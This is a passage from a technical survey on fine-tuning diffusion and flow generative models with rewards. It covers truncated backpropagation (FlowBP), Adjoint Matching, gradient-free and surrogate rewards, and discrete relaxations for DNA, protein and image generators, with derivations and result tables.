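FlowBP (Wang et al., June 2026) extends the idea of sampling along one path and differentiating along another. One update works as follows.

1. The sampler runs all N steps without gradients and stores every state and velocity.
2. The method chooses a small set of active steps and reruns the network on their stored states, this time with gradients.
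3. It rebuilds x_0 from the stored noise by adding up the steps, using the new velocities for the active steps and the stored ones for the rest. The values are the same as before, so the result is exactly the image that the sampler produced.
4. The reward model scores this image, and the gradient flows back through the active steps only.

Activation memory now depends on the number of active steps, not on N. The paper calls this shortened calculation a surrogate trajectory. Training on it requires choosing four things: the image that the reward model scores, the active steps, the weight w_i of each active velocity, and the strength of the bridge.

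The bridge is an optional link at one state x_j that lets some gradient pass from the later part of the path to the earlier part. FlowBP evaluates the velocity there at κx_j + (1−κ)sg(x_j), where sg is the stop-gradient operation. The value of this input is just x_j, but only a fraction κ of the gradient gets through. The full gradient is

dx_0/dθ = −Σ_{i active} w_i ∂v_θ(x_i)/∂θ + κ w_j (∂v_θ(x_j)/∂x_j) Σ_{i active, i > j} w_i ∂v_θ(x_i)/∂θ.

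The first sum contains the direct terms, one for each active step. The second part is the nested term, which describes how the velocity at x_j responds to changes in the earlier active steps. It contains one Jacobian regardless of the rollout's length, and it is zero when κ = 0.

The paper introduces three versions. FlowBP-Sparse has only direct terms, and FlowBP-Bridge adds a bridge. FlowBP-Lagrange keeps LeapAlign's two jumps but makes them more accurate by fitting a polynomial through the velocities at several stored steps within each jump and integrating it. Most earlier methods correspond to particular choices in the formula:

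| Method | Active steps | Weights | Image scored | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | one random late step i | τ_i | Tweedie estimate from x_i | none |
| DRaFT-LV | the last step | τ_1 | finished image and re-noised copies | none |
| DRTune | several steps and the stopping step m | h_i, and τ_m for step m | Tweedie estimate from x_m | none |
| SDO | one random step i | h_i | finished image | none |
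| LeapAlign | k and j | τ_k − τ_j and τ_j | finished image | κ = 0.3 |
| FlowBP-Sparse | 3 or 4 random steps | h_i | finished image | none |
| FlowBP-Bridge | 3 to 5 random steps | h_i | finished image | κ = 0.1 to 1 |
| FlowBP-Lagrange | several steps in each jump | from the polynomial | finished image | κ = 0.1 |

Wang and colleagues do not discuss SDO, but its gradient equals that of FlowBP-Sparse with a single active step. They group DRaFT-LV with the methods whose reward model scores a posterior mean instead of the sampled image. At the last step the two are identical, because an Euler step that ends at noise level 0 lands exactly on the Tweedie estimate, so the criticism applies only to the re-noised copies. DRaFT-K with K of 3 or more does not fit the formula, because it keeps products of two or more Jacobians.

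FlowBP-Sparse is a biased estimate even of the direct terms. It selects steps near the finished image far more often than noisy ones, and it can multiply all the active gradients by a common factor to make up for the steps left out. With three of 25 equal steps active, the full correction is a factor of about 8.3. Removing the preference for late steps would require a different factor for each step, based on how often the method selects it.

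### Results on three image models

Wang and colleagues trained three flow models on the preference score HPSv2.1, using 25 sampling steps and 250 or 300 updates, and tested them on 400 held-out prompts. They also tested FLUX.1-dev on GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the requested objects in the right number, colour and position. The first three columns of results are HPSv2.1 scores.

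| Method | SD3.5-M | FLUX.1-dev | FLUX.2-Klein-base | GenEval (FLUX.1-dev) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.288 | 0.302 | 0.287 | 63.25 |
| ReFL | 0.387 | 0.393 | 0.427 | 65.94 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.382 | 0.390 | 0.423 | 68.31 |
| DRTune | 0.387 | 0.392 | 0.412 | 66.78 |
| LeapAlign | 0.392 | 0.406 | 0.425 | 67.44 |
| FlowBP-Sparse | 0.394 | 0.408 | 0.438 | 68.19 |
| FlowBP-Bridge | 0.397 | 0.412 | 0.439 | 68.75 |
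| FlowBP-Lagrange | 0.400 | 0.413 | 0.432 | 69.88 |

A FlowBP version came first in 14 of 15 comparisons, which include four other automatic scores not used for training. The exception was the prompt-matching score on FLUX.2-Klein-base, where LeapAlign and ReFL both beat all three FlowBP versions. FlowBP's improvement over earlier methods is small compared with its improvement over the pretrained models. On each model, the best earlier method achieved 92–94% of the best FlowBP version's HPSv2.1 gain. Wang and colleagues adjusted several FlowBP settings for each model but used the same settings for the earlier methods on every model. They also do not report how much results varied between repeated runs, so the differences of a few thousandths could partly reflect tuning or chance.

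In the ablations, all five scores on FLUX.1-dev improved when ReFL and DRTune scored the rebuilt finished image instead of the Tweedie estimate. HPSv2.1 rose from 0.393 to 0.399 for ReFL and from 0.392 to 0.400 for DRTune. For FlowBP-Bridge, the training reward was highest at an intermediate κ, because some of the nested gradient helped but too much brought back the amplification that the shorter path was meant to prevent.

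They also tracked the distance between x_0 and x̂_0 while training with LeapAlign. In one interval, the reward collapsed as this mismatch became very large. The polynomial jumps of FlowBP-Lagrange kept the mismatch smaller, and its training avoided the collapse. Wang and colleagues conclude that a large mismatch makes the gradient unreliable and destabilises training. This is plausible, since the reward gradient is then computed at the wrong point. But the collapse could also cause the mismatch, because a network that is already breaking down may produce more sharply curved paths, which a single long jump follows less well.

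### Do early steps go without credit?

Early steps fix the layout and content of an image. *RFSR* (2024) describes the same order in models that sharpen low-resolution images, where overall structure appears first and texture later, so it applies its reward only in the later steps. Training only late steps may be enough for a reward that depends on texture or colour, but it should work less well for one that depends on which objects appear and where.

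When fine-tuning a video generator, *Diffusion-DRF* varied how many of the final steps, out of 25, received a gradient. The video benchmark VBench-2.0 covers creativity, common sense, controllability, human fidelity and physics.

| Final steps trained | VBench-2.0 score | Memory per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.16 | 56 GB |
| 2 | 54.36 | 63 GB |
| 3 | 55.05 | 69 GB |
| 4 | 55.38 | 75 GB |

The pretrained model scored 52.99, and three repeated runs with four steps had a standard deviation of 0.26. Training only the last step therefore made no measurable difference, while training the last four clearly helped. The gain from adding the fourth step is close to the noise. The common sense score improved most, from 52.93 with one step to 56.96 with four.

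The last four steps cover more of the sampling process than their number suggests, because this model spaces its steps unevenly. With the paper's scheduler setting and the usual formula for it, the last step starts at a noise level of 0.17 and the fourth-to-last at 0.49. The experiment therefore supports extending the gradient to about the middle of the noise range, but it did not test the noisier half, where much of the layout forms.

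Two earlier experiments on Stable Diffusion gave conflicting results on how many steps to backpropagate through. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained on HPSv2 for 100 epochs and reached an average reward of 2.91 with K = 1, 3.14 with K = 10 and 3.30 with random K. People also preferred AlignProp's images to ReFL's, by 71% to 29% for quality and 65% to 35% for matching the prompt. Clark and colleagues did better with the last five steps than with all 50. The pretrained models score 2.74 in the AlignProp paper and 0.270 in Clark and colleagues' paper, so AlignProp apparently reports values ten times as large. On a common scale, its best result is 0.330, below the 0.350 that Clark and colleagues reached with five steps after 10,000 updates. The AlignProp comparison may therefore describe an earlier stage of training, which would partly explain the conflict. It also compares random truncation with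 fixed truncation, not with full backpropagation, which collapsed.

The GenEval results only partly fit the prediction. DRaFT-LV trains only the last step, yet it scored 68.31, higher than LeapAlign, DRTune and FlowBP-Sparse. It also had the highest scores for images with two objects (86.36) and for counting (75.00), which both depend on content that is largely settled early. One possible explanation is that the steps share weights, so what the network learns at the last step may carry over to the others. The methods with a bridge did better on other tasks. FlowBP-Bridge scored 27.25 for position, compared with 23.25 for DRaFT-LV, and FlowBP-Lagrange scored 60.00 for giving each object the right attributes, compared with 50.00 for DRaFT-LV.

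FlowBP-Sparse is a poor test of early credit because it hardly trains early steps on this model. It chooses step i with probability proportional to (26 − i)^4, so a single draw has a 66% chance of landing in the last five of the 25 steps and a 1.2% chance of landing in the first ten. FlowBP-Lagrange starts its first jump about a quarter of the way through sampling on average, so it reaches much earlier steps. Its lead on GenEval could come from early credit, from its more accurate jumps, or from both.

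Dou and colleagues made the cleanest comparison, fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 with SDO and with a gradient for the last step only. Both methods train one step per update and score the finished image, so they differ mainly in which step they train. Training only the last step became unstable after a while and generalised poorly to earlier steps, which affected the content of the images. SDO stayed stable and improved the reward faster than random truncation, in about half the running time. This supports giving early steps some credit, even without their Jacobians. But the experiment used only 45 prompts, each asking for a painting of one animal, and its rewards were an aesthetic score and HPSv2. The prompts and rewards put little weight on how several objects are arranged, where the two-cluster example suggests a detached gradient would perform poorly.

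## Carrying reward gradients backwards with an adjoint equation

Shortening the backward path leaves the early steps with little gradient, or with one that omits how later steps respond. The adjoint method, an old technique from control theory, gives every step a full gradient. It runs the sampler forwards, then solves a second equation backwards for the sensitivity of the final reward to each intermediate state. In Adjoint Matching, Domingo-Enrich and colleagues use these sensitivities as regression targets for the generator.

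### Solving for the sensitivities

With time running from 1 to 0, one step of a noisy sampler is

x_{t−h} = x_t + h b(x_t, t) + √h σ(t) ε.

Here h is the step size, b is the drift, and hσ(t)² is the variance of the step's noise. After a rollout, set a_0 = ∇r(x_0) and work back towards the noise with

a_t = a_{t−h} + h ∇b(x_t, t)ᵀ a_{t−h}.

As h shrinks, this becomes the adjoint equation da/dt = ∇b(x_t, t)ᵀ a. The vector a_t is the derivative of the final reward that backpropagation computes as λ_t. As with checkpointing, the software reruns the network at each stored state to get the vector-Jacobian product, so it doesn't have to keep the computation graph of the whole rollout.

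The adjoint equation alone therefore offers little new. The discrete adjoint method differentiates the solver's own operations, while the continuous adjoint method first derives the adjoint equation and then solves it numerically. Both converge to the same gradient as the steps get smaller. Adjoint Matching differs from both in the Jacobians it multiplies and in how it uses a_t.

### Initial-value bias and the memoryless schedule

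Fine-tuning changes the drift from b_ref to b_ref + σu, where u is called the control. The KL penalty for one step is then h‖u‖²/2, and the KL-penalised objective becomes a stochastic-control problem:

maximise E[r(x_0) − (α/2) ∫ ‖u(x_t, t)‖² dt].

The best control is σ∇v_t/α, the continuous-time form of the shift along the soft value gradient. It misses the tilted target when the finished sample depends on the starting noise x_1, because the control cannot change how often each x_1 occurs. The optimal sampler therefore reweights the outcomes separately for each x_1:

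p_opt(x_1, x_0) = p_ref(x_1, x_0) exp((r(x_0) − v_1(x_1))/α).

The term v_1(x_1) is the initial-value bias. A starting noise that is likely to lead to low reward keeps its original probability. In the one-dimensional example with α = 0.1, if the sampler leaves a correlation of 0.9 between x_1 and x_0, the optimum has mean 1.31 and variance 0.16, whereas the tilted target has mean 1.82 and variance 0.09.

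The memoryless schedule removes the bias by making v_1 a constant. For the usual flow recipe, it is σ(t)² = 2t/(1−t), which is infinite at pure noise and zero at the clean end. Other schedules can also erase the starting noise, but Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that only this one preserves the relation between velocity and score, which lets developers sample the fine-tuned model with any amount of noise, including none. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) adds that a model trained with a non-memoryless schedule must also generate with that schedule.

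The schedule in the proof calls for infinite noise at the noisy end, which no program can add, so Domingo-Enrich and colleagues approximated it with σ² = 2(t+h)/(1−t+h). With 40 steps, this gives 82 at the noisy end. The offset h also raises the noise slightly at the clean end, which sped up training because it let the model change more there. *Physics-Constrained Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Models for Generation and Inverse Problems* (2025) multiplies the schedule by a factor below 1 to stabilise training.

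### What the lean adjoint leaves out

Once the objective includes KL costs, a_t is the derivative of the reward-to-go along the rollout, and its equation gains a second term:

da/dt = (∇b_ref)ᵀ a + (∇u)ᵀ(σa − αu).

Lee and colleagues note that, for any fixed control, the average of a_t over rollouts from x_t is the gradient of the expected reward-to-go. One could therefore train u by regressing it onto σa_t/α. This gives the same weight gradient as the continuous adjoint, so it is not yet a new algorithm.

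The lean adjoint ã_t drops the second term, leaving

dã/dt = (∇b_ref)ᵀ ã, with ã_0 = ∇r(x_0).

This removes the derivatives of the control and the KL cost. At the optimum, αu equals the average of σa given x_t and the bracket averages to zero at every state, so the lean and full adjoints have the same average.

The proof also has to rule out other controls. Suppose training settles on a control that matches the average lean adjoint. Then its bracket, with ã in place of a, also averages to zero, so adding the missing term back changes nothing. The average lean adjoint therefore solves the full equation, which has only one solution, and only the optimal control satisfies the resulting condition. *Foundations of Schrödinger Bridges for Generative Modeling* (2026) presents the same result in textbook form. Before training reaches the optimum, however, ã_t is a biased estimate of the gradient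 of the reward-to-go, and the updates do not follow the gradient of the objective.

In the one-dimensional example, the targets correct themselves as the sampler trains. The lean adjoint there is ∇r(x_0) multiplied by (1−t)/((1−t)² + t²). This factor equals 1 at t = 0.5, so ã_t is 2 − x_0. At the start of training, completions from x_t = 0 average 0 and the average target is 2, the slope of the hard value function. Under the optimal sampler, completions average 1.67 and the average target is 1/3, the slope of the soft value function. The method reaches the soft value gradient without computing an average of exp(r/α).

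One round of training for a flow model has three steps:

1. Sample with the current model under the memoryless schedule and store the states, without gradients.
2. Compute ∇r at the finished image and sweep backwards through the reference model's Jacobians to get every ã_t.
3. Update the weights to reduce the sum of ‖(2/σ)(v_θ − v_ref) + σã_t/α‖² over the steps, holding the states and adjoints constant.

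The last step moves the velocity at x_t towards v_ref − (t/(1−t))ã_t/α. This step differentiates each network evaluation separately, so the evaluations can run in parallel. The method still needs a differentiable reward, a backward sweep for every rollout, and a stochastic sampler during training.

### The 2024 experiments

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues fine-tuned their own text-to-image flow model on the preference score ImageReward. They gave each method roughly the same running time, about 33 to 48 hours, and repeated every run three times. The table shows results for noise-free sampling after training. ClipScore measures how well an image matches its prompt, and diversity measures how much the images for one prompt differ. Adjoint Matching and both adjoint baselines used α = 0.00008.

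| Method | ImageReward | ClipScore | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | −0.92 | 28.32 | 17.89 | 56.53 |
| ReFL | 0.71 | 30.06 | 23.06 | 32.69 |
| DRaFT-1 | 1.25 | 30.95 | 24.37 | 27.39 |
| DRaFT-40 | 0.42 | 30.07 | 24.06 | 36.53 |
| Discrete adjoint | −0.55 | 29.28 | 19.73 | 53.36 |
| Continuous adjoint | −0.25 | 29.49 | 21.34 | 48.41 |
| Adjoint Matching | 0.78 | 31.65 | 24.49 | 37.24 |

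DRaFT-1 raised the training reward most. Adjoint Matching's HPSv2 score differed from DRaFT-1's by no more than the standard errors, and its samples were noticeably more diverse. With α = 0.001, Adjoint Matching's diversity rose to 43.10 and its HPSv2 score fell to 23.29, so developers can trade reward for diversity by adjusting the penalty through α. DRaFT has no such penalty and relies on stopping training early.

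The comparison with the other two adjoint methods better isolates the effect of the lean adjoint, because all three have the same objective and the same optimum. Their results differ mostly because of how far each method got in the time available. The discrete adjoint, which is full backpropagation with a KL penalty, was unstable at the learning rate used for the other methods and had to be trained at half that rate.

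The gain did not come from faster updates. An iteration took about 35 seconds with DRaFT-1, 152 with the discrete adjoint, 156 with Adjoint Matching, and 204 with the continuous adjoint, which also has to differentiate the control. Adjoint Matching saved time by computing the regression loss at only 20 of the 40 steps, always including the last ten.

### Removing the noise or the backward sweep

The 2024 model was proprietary. *A unified perspective on fine-tuning and sampling with diffusion and flow models* (Domingo-Enrich, Du and Albergo, 2026) repeated the experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3, without including competing methods, and found the same trade-off between reward and diversity. *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026) describes using the idea for flow models that generate actions rather than images, where the gradient comes from a critic, a network that predicts how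 good an action is.

Some variants replace the stochastic sampler with a deterministic one. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) finds that the memoryless schedule creates a problem of scale, and runs both the rollout and the adjoint along the deterministic flow. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) also uses deterministic control. It argues that aiming for the tilted target is too restrictive, and that solving the adjoint equation accurately requires many fine steps, which takes a lot of compute for large models. A deterministic sampler is not memoryless, so these variants give up the guarantee of reaching the tilted target.

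When the reference distribution is Gaussian, the lean adjoint has a closed form, so the backward sweep is unnecessary. Adjoint Sampling, a 2025 method for sampling from a known energy function, uses this closed form. It also replaces the stored states with new ones, made by adding noise to each finished sample several times.

*Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (Bergmeister, Jegelka and colleagues, 2026) applies the second idea to image generators. Its method, RAM, estimates the adjoint from reward values alone, so it needs no stochastic rollout, backward sweep or reward gradient. To do this, it omits future KL penalties, which biases the result except in special cases such as a Gaussian reference with a linear reward.

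Among the estimators that kept those costs in a two-dimensional test, a full backward sweep had much lower variance than the two options that needed less compute, but RAM had the lowest variance of all. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, RAM matched the best reward of Flow-GRPO, a policy-gradient method, in 34 to 50 times fewer training steps. On one task, each RAM step took 0.66 GPU-hours, compared with 0.70 for Flow-GRPO.

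Bergmeister and colleagues describe full adjoint integration as computationally demanding and numerically delicate, and conclude that RAM is the only estimator they considered that scales to text-to-image models. They did not test the lean adjoint with reward gradients, which Domingo-Enrich, Du and Albergo had already run on Stable Diffusion 3. The lean adjoint is therefore feasible at this scale, but none of these papers compares it with RAM on the same model and reward.

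### Do the Jacobians still explode?

Computing the lean adjoint multiplies together one Jacobian per step, as backpropagation does, and nothing in its equation limits the size of the product. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues report that ã_t grew roughly exponentially towards the noisy end. The regression target multiplies ã_t by σ(t), which is also largest there. They capped each step's loss at a threshold, so a step whose loss exceeds it contributes no gradient. Nearly all the loss terms for the last ten steps stayed below the threshold, but only about a quarter of those for the first ten did. The model therefore learned the early steps mostly from the smaller targets, and the proof that training ends at the optimum does not cover a regression that discards the largest ones.

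The full adjoint's vectors were so much longer than the lean version's that the continuous-adjoint baseline needed a threshold 1,000 times higher. The team considers this a major reason for the lean version's better results.

Domingo-Enrich, Du and Albergo prove that the lean adjoint stays small if the log-density of the reference distribution curves downwards everywhere at least as sharply as that of a standard normal, which is a strong assumption. Under it, the length of ã_t is at most (1−t)/((1−t)² + t²) times that of ∇r(x_0). This factor never exceeds 1.21 and falls to zero at pure noise. Image distributions break the assumption because they have many separate peaks, but they argue that the adjoint still shrinks while a path stays near one peak. This is hard to reconcile with the exponential growth seen in 2024, and the paper's experiments compare image scores, not adjoint lengths.

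In the two-cluster example, a sample at x_t = 0 and t = 0.5 lies exactly on the boundary between the clusters. Under the deterministic flow, the derivative of x_0 with respect to x_t is 538. Under the memoryless schedule, fresh noise sends some completions to each cluster, and the derivative averages 5.5. A regression learns this average, so the noise makes its task much easier. The derivative along a single rollout can still be extreme. It would be about 145,000 if the noise happened to keep the path on the boundary until the end.

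Adjoint Matching keeps the Jacobian product but makes it less harmful. The Jacobians come from the frozen reference model, so fine-tuning cannot make that model more chaotic. Each step also has its own loss term, so the team could discard an enormous target at a noisy step and keep the useful ones near the finished image. Clipping the summed gradient in ordinary backpropagation would also have shrunk the contributions of those late steps.

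## Rewards and outputs that have no useful derivative

Full backpropagation, its truncated versions and Adjoint Matching all start from ∇r(x_0), the gradient of the reward at the finished sample, but sometimes no useful gradient exists. A physics simulation, a human judge or a text-recognition program may return only a number, without a derivative. An object count or a pass-or-fail test is constant except where it jumps, so its derivative is zero wherever it exists. DNA, proteins and text consist of discrete symbols, which cannot change by a small amount.

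A black-box reward may still be smooth, in which case a developer could estimate its gradient by slightly changing one coordinate at a time and scoring each result. But Stable Diffusion's compressed image has 16,384 coordinates, so a single gradient would take 16,385 reward evaluations. If the reward is file size, the estimate would usually be zero, because file size is a whole number of bytes and most tiny changes to an image leave it unchanged.

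### A reward with one jump

Suppose the reward is 1 if x exceeds 2 and 0 otherwise, where x is drawn from N(μ, 1) with μ = 0. The average reward is the probability that x exceeds 2, about 2.3%. Its true derivative with respect to μ is the normal density at 2, about 0.054. The first-order estimate is zero on every sample, so its variance is also zero and can't be used to detect the error.

The zeroth-order estimate is r(x)x, which equals x for the few samples above 2 and zero for the rest. Its mean equals the derivative, 0.054, and its variance is 0.128. Bringing its standard error down to a tenth of the derivative takes about 4,400 samples, or 4,200 with the average reward as a baseline. It takes this many because success is rare. At μ = 2, where half the samples pass, the same relative precision takes only 57 samples with a baseline.

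Smoothing the jump slightly makes the first-order estimate correct on average but too noisy to be useful. Suppose the reward rises from 0 to 1 along a ramp of width 0.01 centred on 2. The slope is 100 on the ramp, and a sample lands there with probability 0.00054. The variance is then 5.4, which is 42 times that of the zeroth-order estimate. A batch of 100 samples has a 95% chance of missing the ramp, and the estimate is then zero again, with no visible variance. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias. In this example, the first-order estimate has the lower variance only when the ramp is at least about half a standard deviation wide.

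### Mixing the two estimators

Suh and colleagues studied the problem in simulated physical systems, where collisions and friction create jumps. They also found high variance even without jumps. In one task, a block pushes another towards a target, and a spring models the contact between them. Learning was faster with first-order gradients when the spring was soft, but faster with zeroth-order gradients when it was 100 times stiffer.

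A jump can also change which solution training finds. In a task where a ball must strike a pivoting bar, training with the first-order gradient kept increasing the momentum transferred until the ball missed the bar, and it could not recover because the reward is flat there. The zeroth-order gradient reflects the misses, so training with it settled at a safe distance from them.

They proposed the mixture

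g = w g_1 + (1−w) g_0,

where g_1 and g_0 are the first-order and zeroth-order batch averages. Weighting by variance alone would set w = s_0²/(s_0² + s_1²), where s_0² and s_1² are the measured variances. With the step reward, s_1² is zero, so all the weight would go to the wrong estimate. They therefore cap w so that w‖g_1 − g_0‖ + e stays below a chosen tolerance, where e is a confidence bound on the error of g_0. If e alone exceeds the tolerance, the method uses only g_0. On a task with a paddle and a bouncing ball, the mixture learned slightly faster than the zeroth-order gradient, while the first-order gradient still missed many balls.

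The tolerance is hard to set. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments and confirmed that jumps mislead variance weighting. But the tolerance had to range from 0.005 to 100 million across tasks, and with small batches the mixture often fell back on the zeroth-order gradient g_0 unnecessarily. The paper's replacement method checks whether the slopes vary enough to explain how much the reward varies. If they don't, the method treats this as a sign of a jump and uses only g_0. One setting of the new method worked on all of these tasks.

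On three standard simulated robots, however, Onoda and colleagues got good results by weighting the estimates by variance at every time step, without checking for jumps. Ordinary variance was the main problem in those simulations, even with stiffened contacts. A neural preference score probably behaves like those simulations, whereas an object count behaves like the step reward. A black-box reward has no g_1 to mix in.

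### Training a differentiable stand-in

Another option is to train a neural network to predict the reward and then differentiate the network. Training it requires many scored samples. In *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization*, Wang, Uehara and colleagues (2024) used laboratory measurements of about 700,000 DNA sequences to train predictors of how strongly a sequence activates genes in liver cells. For protein stability, they had about 500,000 sequences, but these were variants of only 333 protein domains.

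If developers can query the reward freely, the generator can supply the samples. Jia, Nan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward*, introduced LaSRO for image generators that take only two steps. It works in two stages:

1. The generator makes several images for a prompt. The true reward picks a better and a worse one, and the stand-in learns to give the better one a higher score.
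2. The generator trains on the stand-in's gradient. At intervals, the stand-in trains again on newly scored images from the current generator.

One of their rewards uses a vision-language model to check whether each object in the prompt is present and has the right attributes, and counts only "yes" or "no" answers. An earlier version averaged the model's confidence in "yes", which gives a more gradual signal. When such a confidence score is available, using it may be simpler than learning a stand-in for the yes-or-no reward.

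LaSRO raised the generator's ImageReward score from 0.781 to 0.998, while the best of three methods without reward gradients reached 0.836. ImageReward is differentiable, but all four methods treated it as a black box. This comparison favours stand-in rewards like LaSRO's, because the second step of these generators adds no noise, so a policy gradient can train only the first. Policy gradients do not have this handicap on samplers with many noisy steps. In a separate test, LaSRO also beat training on ImageReward's own gradient.

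A stand-in can predict rewards accurately and still have the wrong slope. For example, adding 0.01 sin(1000x) to a reward changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 10. A perfect stand-in for the step reward is useless because it has the same zero derivative. The smoother stand-in Φ((x−2)/0.5) gives a first-order estimate that averages 0.072 at μ = 0. That is a third larger than the true gradient, but the estimate has only a quarter of the variance of the zeroth-order one.

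The training loss also matters, because a ranking loss trains the stand-in to predict which sample is better but not by how much, and the tilted target depends on the size of reward differences. *TDM-R1* (2026) criticises learning from pairs for discarding this detail and trains its stand-in on groups of scored samples. Other methods fit the slope more directly, using reward differences between pairs of points. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) describes this as inaccurate when data are scarce, and first trains the stand-in on artificial functions.

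Errors grow as the generator leaves the region that the training data cover. For the smooth reward −(x−2)²/2 from the earlier one-dimensional example and training data from N(0, 1), the best straight-line fit is 2x − 2.5, which explains 89% of the reward's variance on the data. But at x = 4 it predicts 5.5, while the true reward is −2. With α = 0.1, the true tilted target has mean 1.82. Tilting by the straight line instead gives a target with mean 20 and an average true reward of −162.5.

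*Locality-aware Surrogates for Gradient-based Black-box Optimization* (2025) addresses this by making new reward queries during optimisation, much as LaSRO retrains its stand-in. In *VARD*, Dai, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict the final reward from noisy states and update it along with the generator. They used this method to get a protein generator to produce more beta-sheets, a structure the original model rarely made. Uehara and colleagues warn that when no new measurements are possible, the region outside the data can be very large.

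### Relaxing a discrete choice

A differentiable stand-in for the reward does not solve the problem of discrete outputs. A masked diffusion model starts with a sequence of blanks and fills them in over many steps. At each step, the network gives a probability for every symbol, and the sampler draws one. A tiny change in the probabilities usually leaves the drawn symbol unchanged but occasionally replaces it with another.

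The Gumbel-softmax relaxation turns the draw into a differentiable calculation. It adds independent noise G_i from the Gumbel distribution to the log-probability of each symbol. The symbol with the largest sum is an exact draw from the original probabilities. The relaxation replaces this maximum with the weights

y_i = exp((log π_i + G_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log π_j + G_j)/τ),

where τ is a temperature. Suppose the probabilities of A, C and G are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the noise values are 0.1, 1.5 and 0.4. C has the largest sum. With τ = 1, the result is a blend of 43% A, 49% C and 8% G, and with τ = 0.1 it is 19% A and 81% C. As τ falls further, the blend approaches pure C.

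Wang, Uehara and colleagues use this relaxation in DRAKES, which passes the blended sequence from step to step and backpropagates the reward through it. The printed algorithm leaves out the logarithm that the trick needs in front of π. The team found it better to cut off the gradient partway, as with image models, and they include a KL penalty.

Many reward models accept only actual symbols, not blends of them, according to *Plug-and-Play Guidance for Discrete Diffusion Models via Gradient-Informed Logit Correction* (2026). The straight-through version therefore gives the reward model the drawn symbol but computes the gradient as if the model had received the blend. DRAKES offers this as an option.

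The straight-through gradient is biased. Suppose there are two symbols, 0 and 1, and the reward network computes x³. The rewards are then 0 and 1, the same as if the network computed x. But at low temperature, the average straight-through gradient is proportional to the mean of the slopes at 0 and 1, which is (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5. On the same scale, the correct value is 1. If the network instead computes x − 0.2 sin(2πx), it gives the same rewards, but the gradient has the wrong sign. The gradient depends on how the network behaves between real symbols, where it has no training data.

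*Beyond ReinMax* (2026) describes lower temperatures as reducing bias but increasing variance. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025) proves that some bias remains even as the temperature τ goes to zero, because the drawn symbol and the blend still differ. Without the straight-through step, the low-temperature limit in the two-symbol example is correct, but the reward network then has to score blends.

### Results on DNA and proteins

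Wang, Uehara and colleagues tested DRAKES on DNA sequences 200 letters long. One predictor supplied the reward, and another, trained on different chromosomes, estimated the activity of the generated sequences. Different chromosomes contain many similar sequences, so the two predictors can make the same errors. The researchers therefore also used a separate classifier to predict whether the DNA would be accessible in liver cells, as active sequences should be. The last column compares the frequencies of three-letter patterns in the generated sequences with those in highly active natural DNA.

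| Method | Predicted activity | Judged accessible | Pattern correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.17 | 1.5% | −0.061 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 5.04 | 92.1% | 0.746 |
| DRAKES without KL penalty | 6.44 | 82.5% | 0.307 |
| DRAKES | 5.61 | 92.5% | 0.887 |
| D-DOIT-Q | 6.19 | 91.7% | 0.894 |

Backpropagation through the relaxation works here despite its bias. On proteins, the share of sequences predicted to be both stable and correctly folded rose from 34.4% to 78.6%. Without the KL penalty, every sequence had a favourable stability score, but only 34.1% folded correctly. These are all computer predictions, not laboratory tests.

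Reward gradients are not essential for this task. *Iterative Distillation for Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models in Biomolecular Design* (2025) reports that a method using only reward values achieves higher predicted activity than DRAKES. D-DOIT-Q, from *D-DOIT* (2026), steers the generator during sampling without changing its weights. Sampling is slower because each guided step needs several extra network passes and reward evaluations.

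The theory of the optimal sampler does not require a gradient either. Wang, Uehara and colleagues prove that the best rate of jumping from sequence x to sequence y is

q_opt(x→y) = q_ref(x→y) exp((v(y) − v(x))/α),

where v is the soft value function. A difference in value takes the place of the value gradient. The difficulty is the number of neighbours, since a fully masked 200-letter DNA sequence has 800 possible one-letter changes. *Discrete Adjoint Matching* (2026) extends Adjoint Matching to this setting by estimating the exponential of the value difference.

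### Policy gradients for discrete flows

Zeroth-order methods need only the probability of each draw, so in principle they work with discrete symbols. *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) applied them to masked models with rewards that need not be differentiable. *dFlowGRPO* (Wan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to discrete flow models, which can start from random symbols instead of blanks and revise symbols they have already chosen. It builds on GRPO, which compares several samples for the same prompt and makes the steps behind the better ones more likely.

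GRPO needs the ratio of each step's probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones. In a masked model, this ratio is a product over the symbols just filled in. In a general discrete flow, the network draws a guess at the final symbol, and a fixed rule then determines whether the current symbol changes and to what. Many guesses can lead to the same change, so the probability of a change is an average over guesses. dFlowGRPO estimates this average from 24 guesses, all drawn from the same network output. With only one guess, the ratio does not depend on the change the sampler made.

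Each image in Wan and colleagues' experiments has 576 symbols. If the probability of every symbol's change rose by 1%, the full ratio would rise by a factor of about 308. They instead use the geometric mean of the symbol ratios, which would rise by 1%.

Fine-tuning FUDOKI, a model that generates images and answers questions about them, with GenEval as the reward raised its GenEval score from 61% to 93%. The original model scores 77% with classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the prompt's influence, so half of the gain makes up for leaving guidance out. On counting alone, the fine-tuned model reached 92%, against 56% for the original with guidance. Rewarding correct answers to science questions raised accuracy from 75.1% to 81.1%.

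Using 24 guesses also saved computing time. In training on PickScore, the model with 24 guesses reached 22.50 after 236 GPU-hours, while the version with one guess needed 305 GPU-hours to reach 22.47. Training collapsed with two simpler approximations of the probability ratio. Adding a KL penalty to the GenEval run did not lower its final score of 93%, and it improved most of the other image scores.

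## Learning or approximating the soft value function

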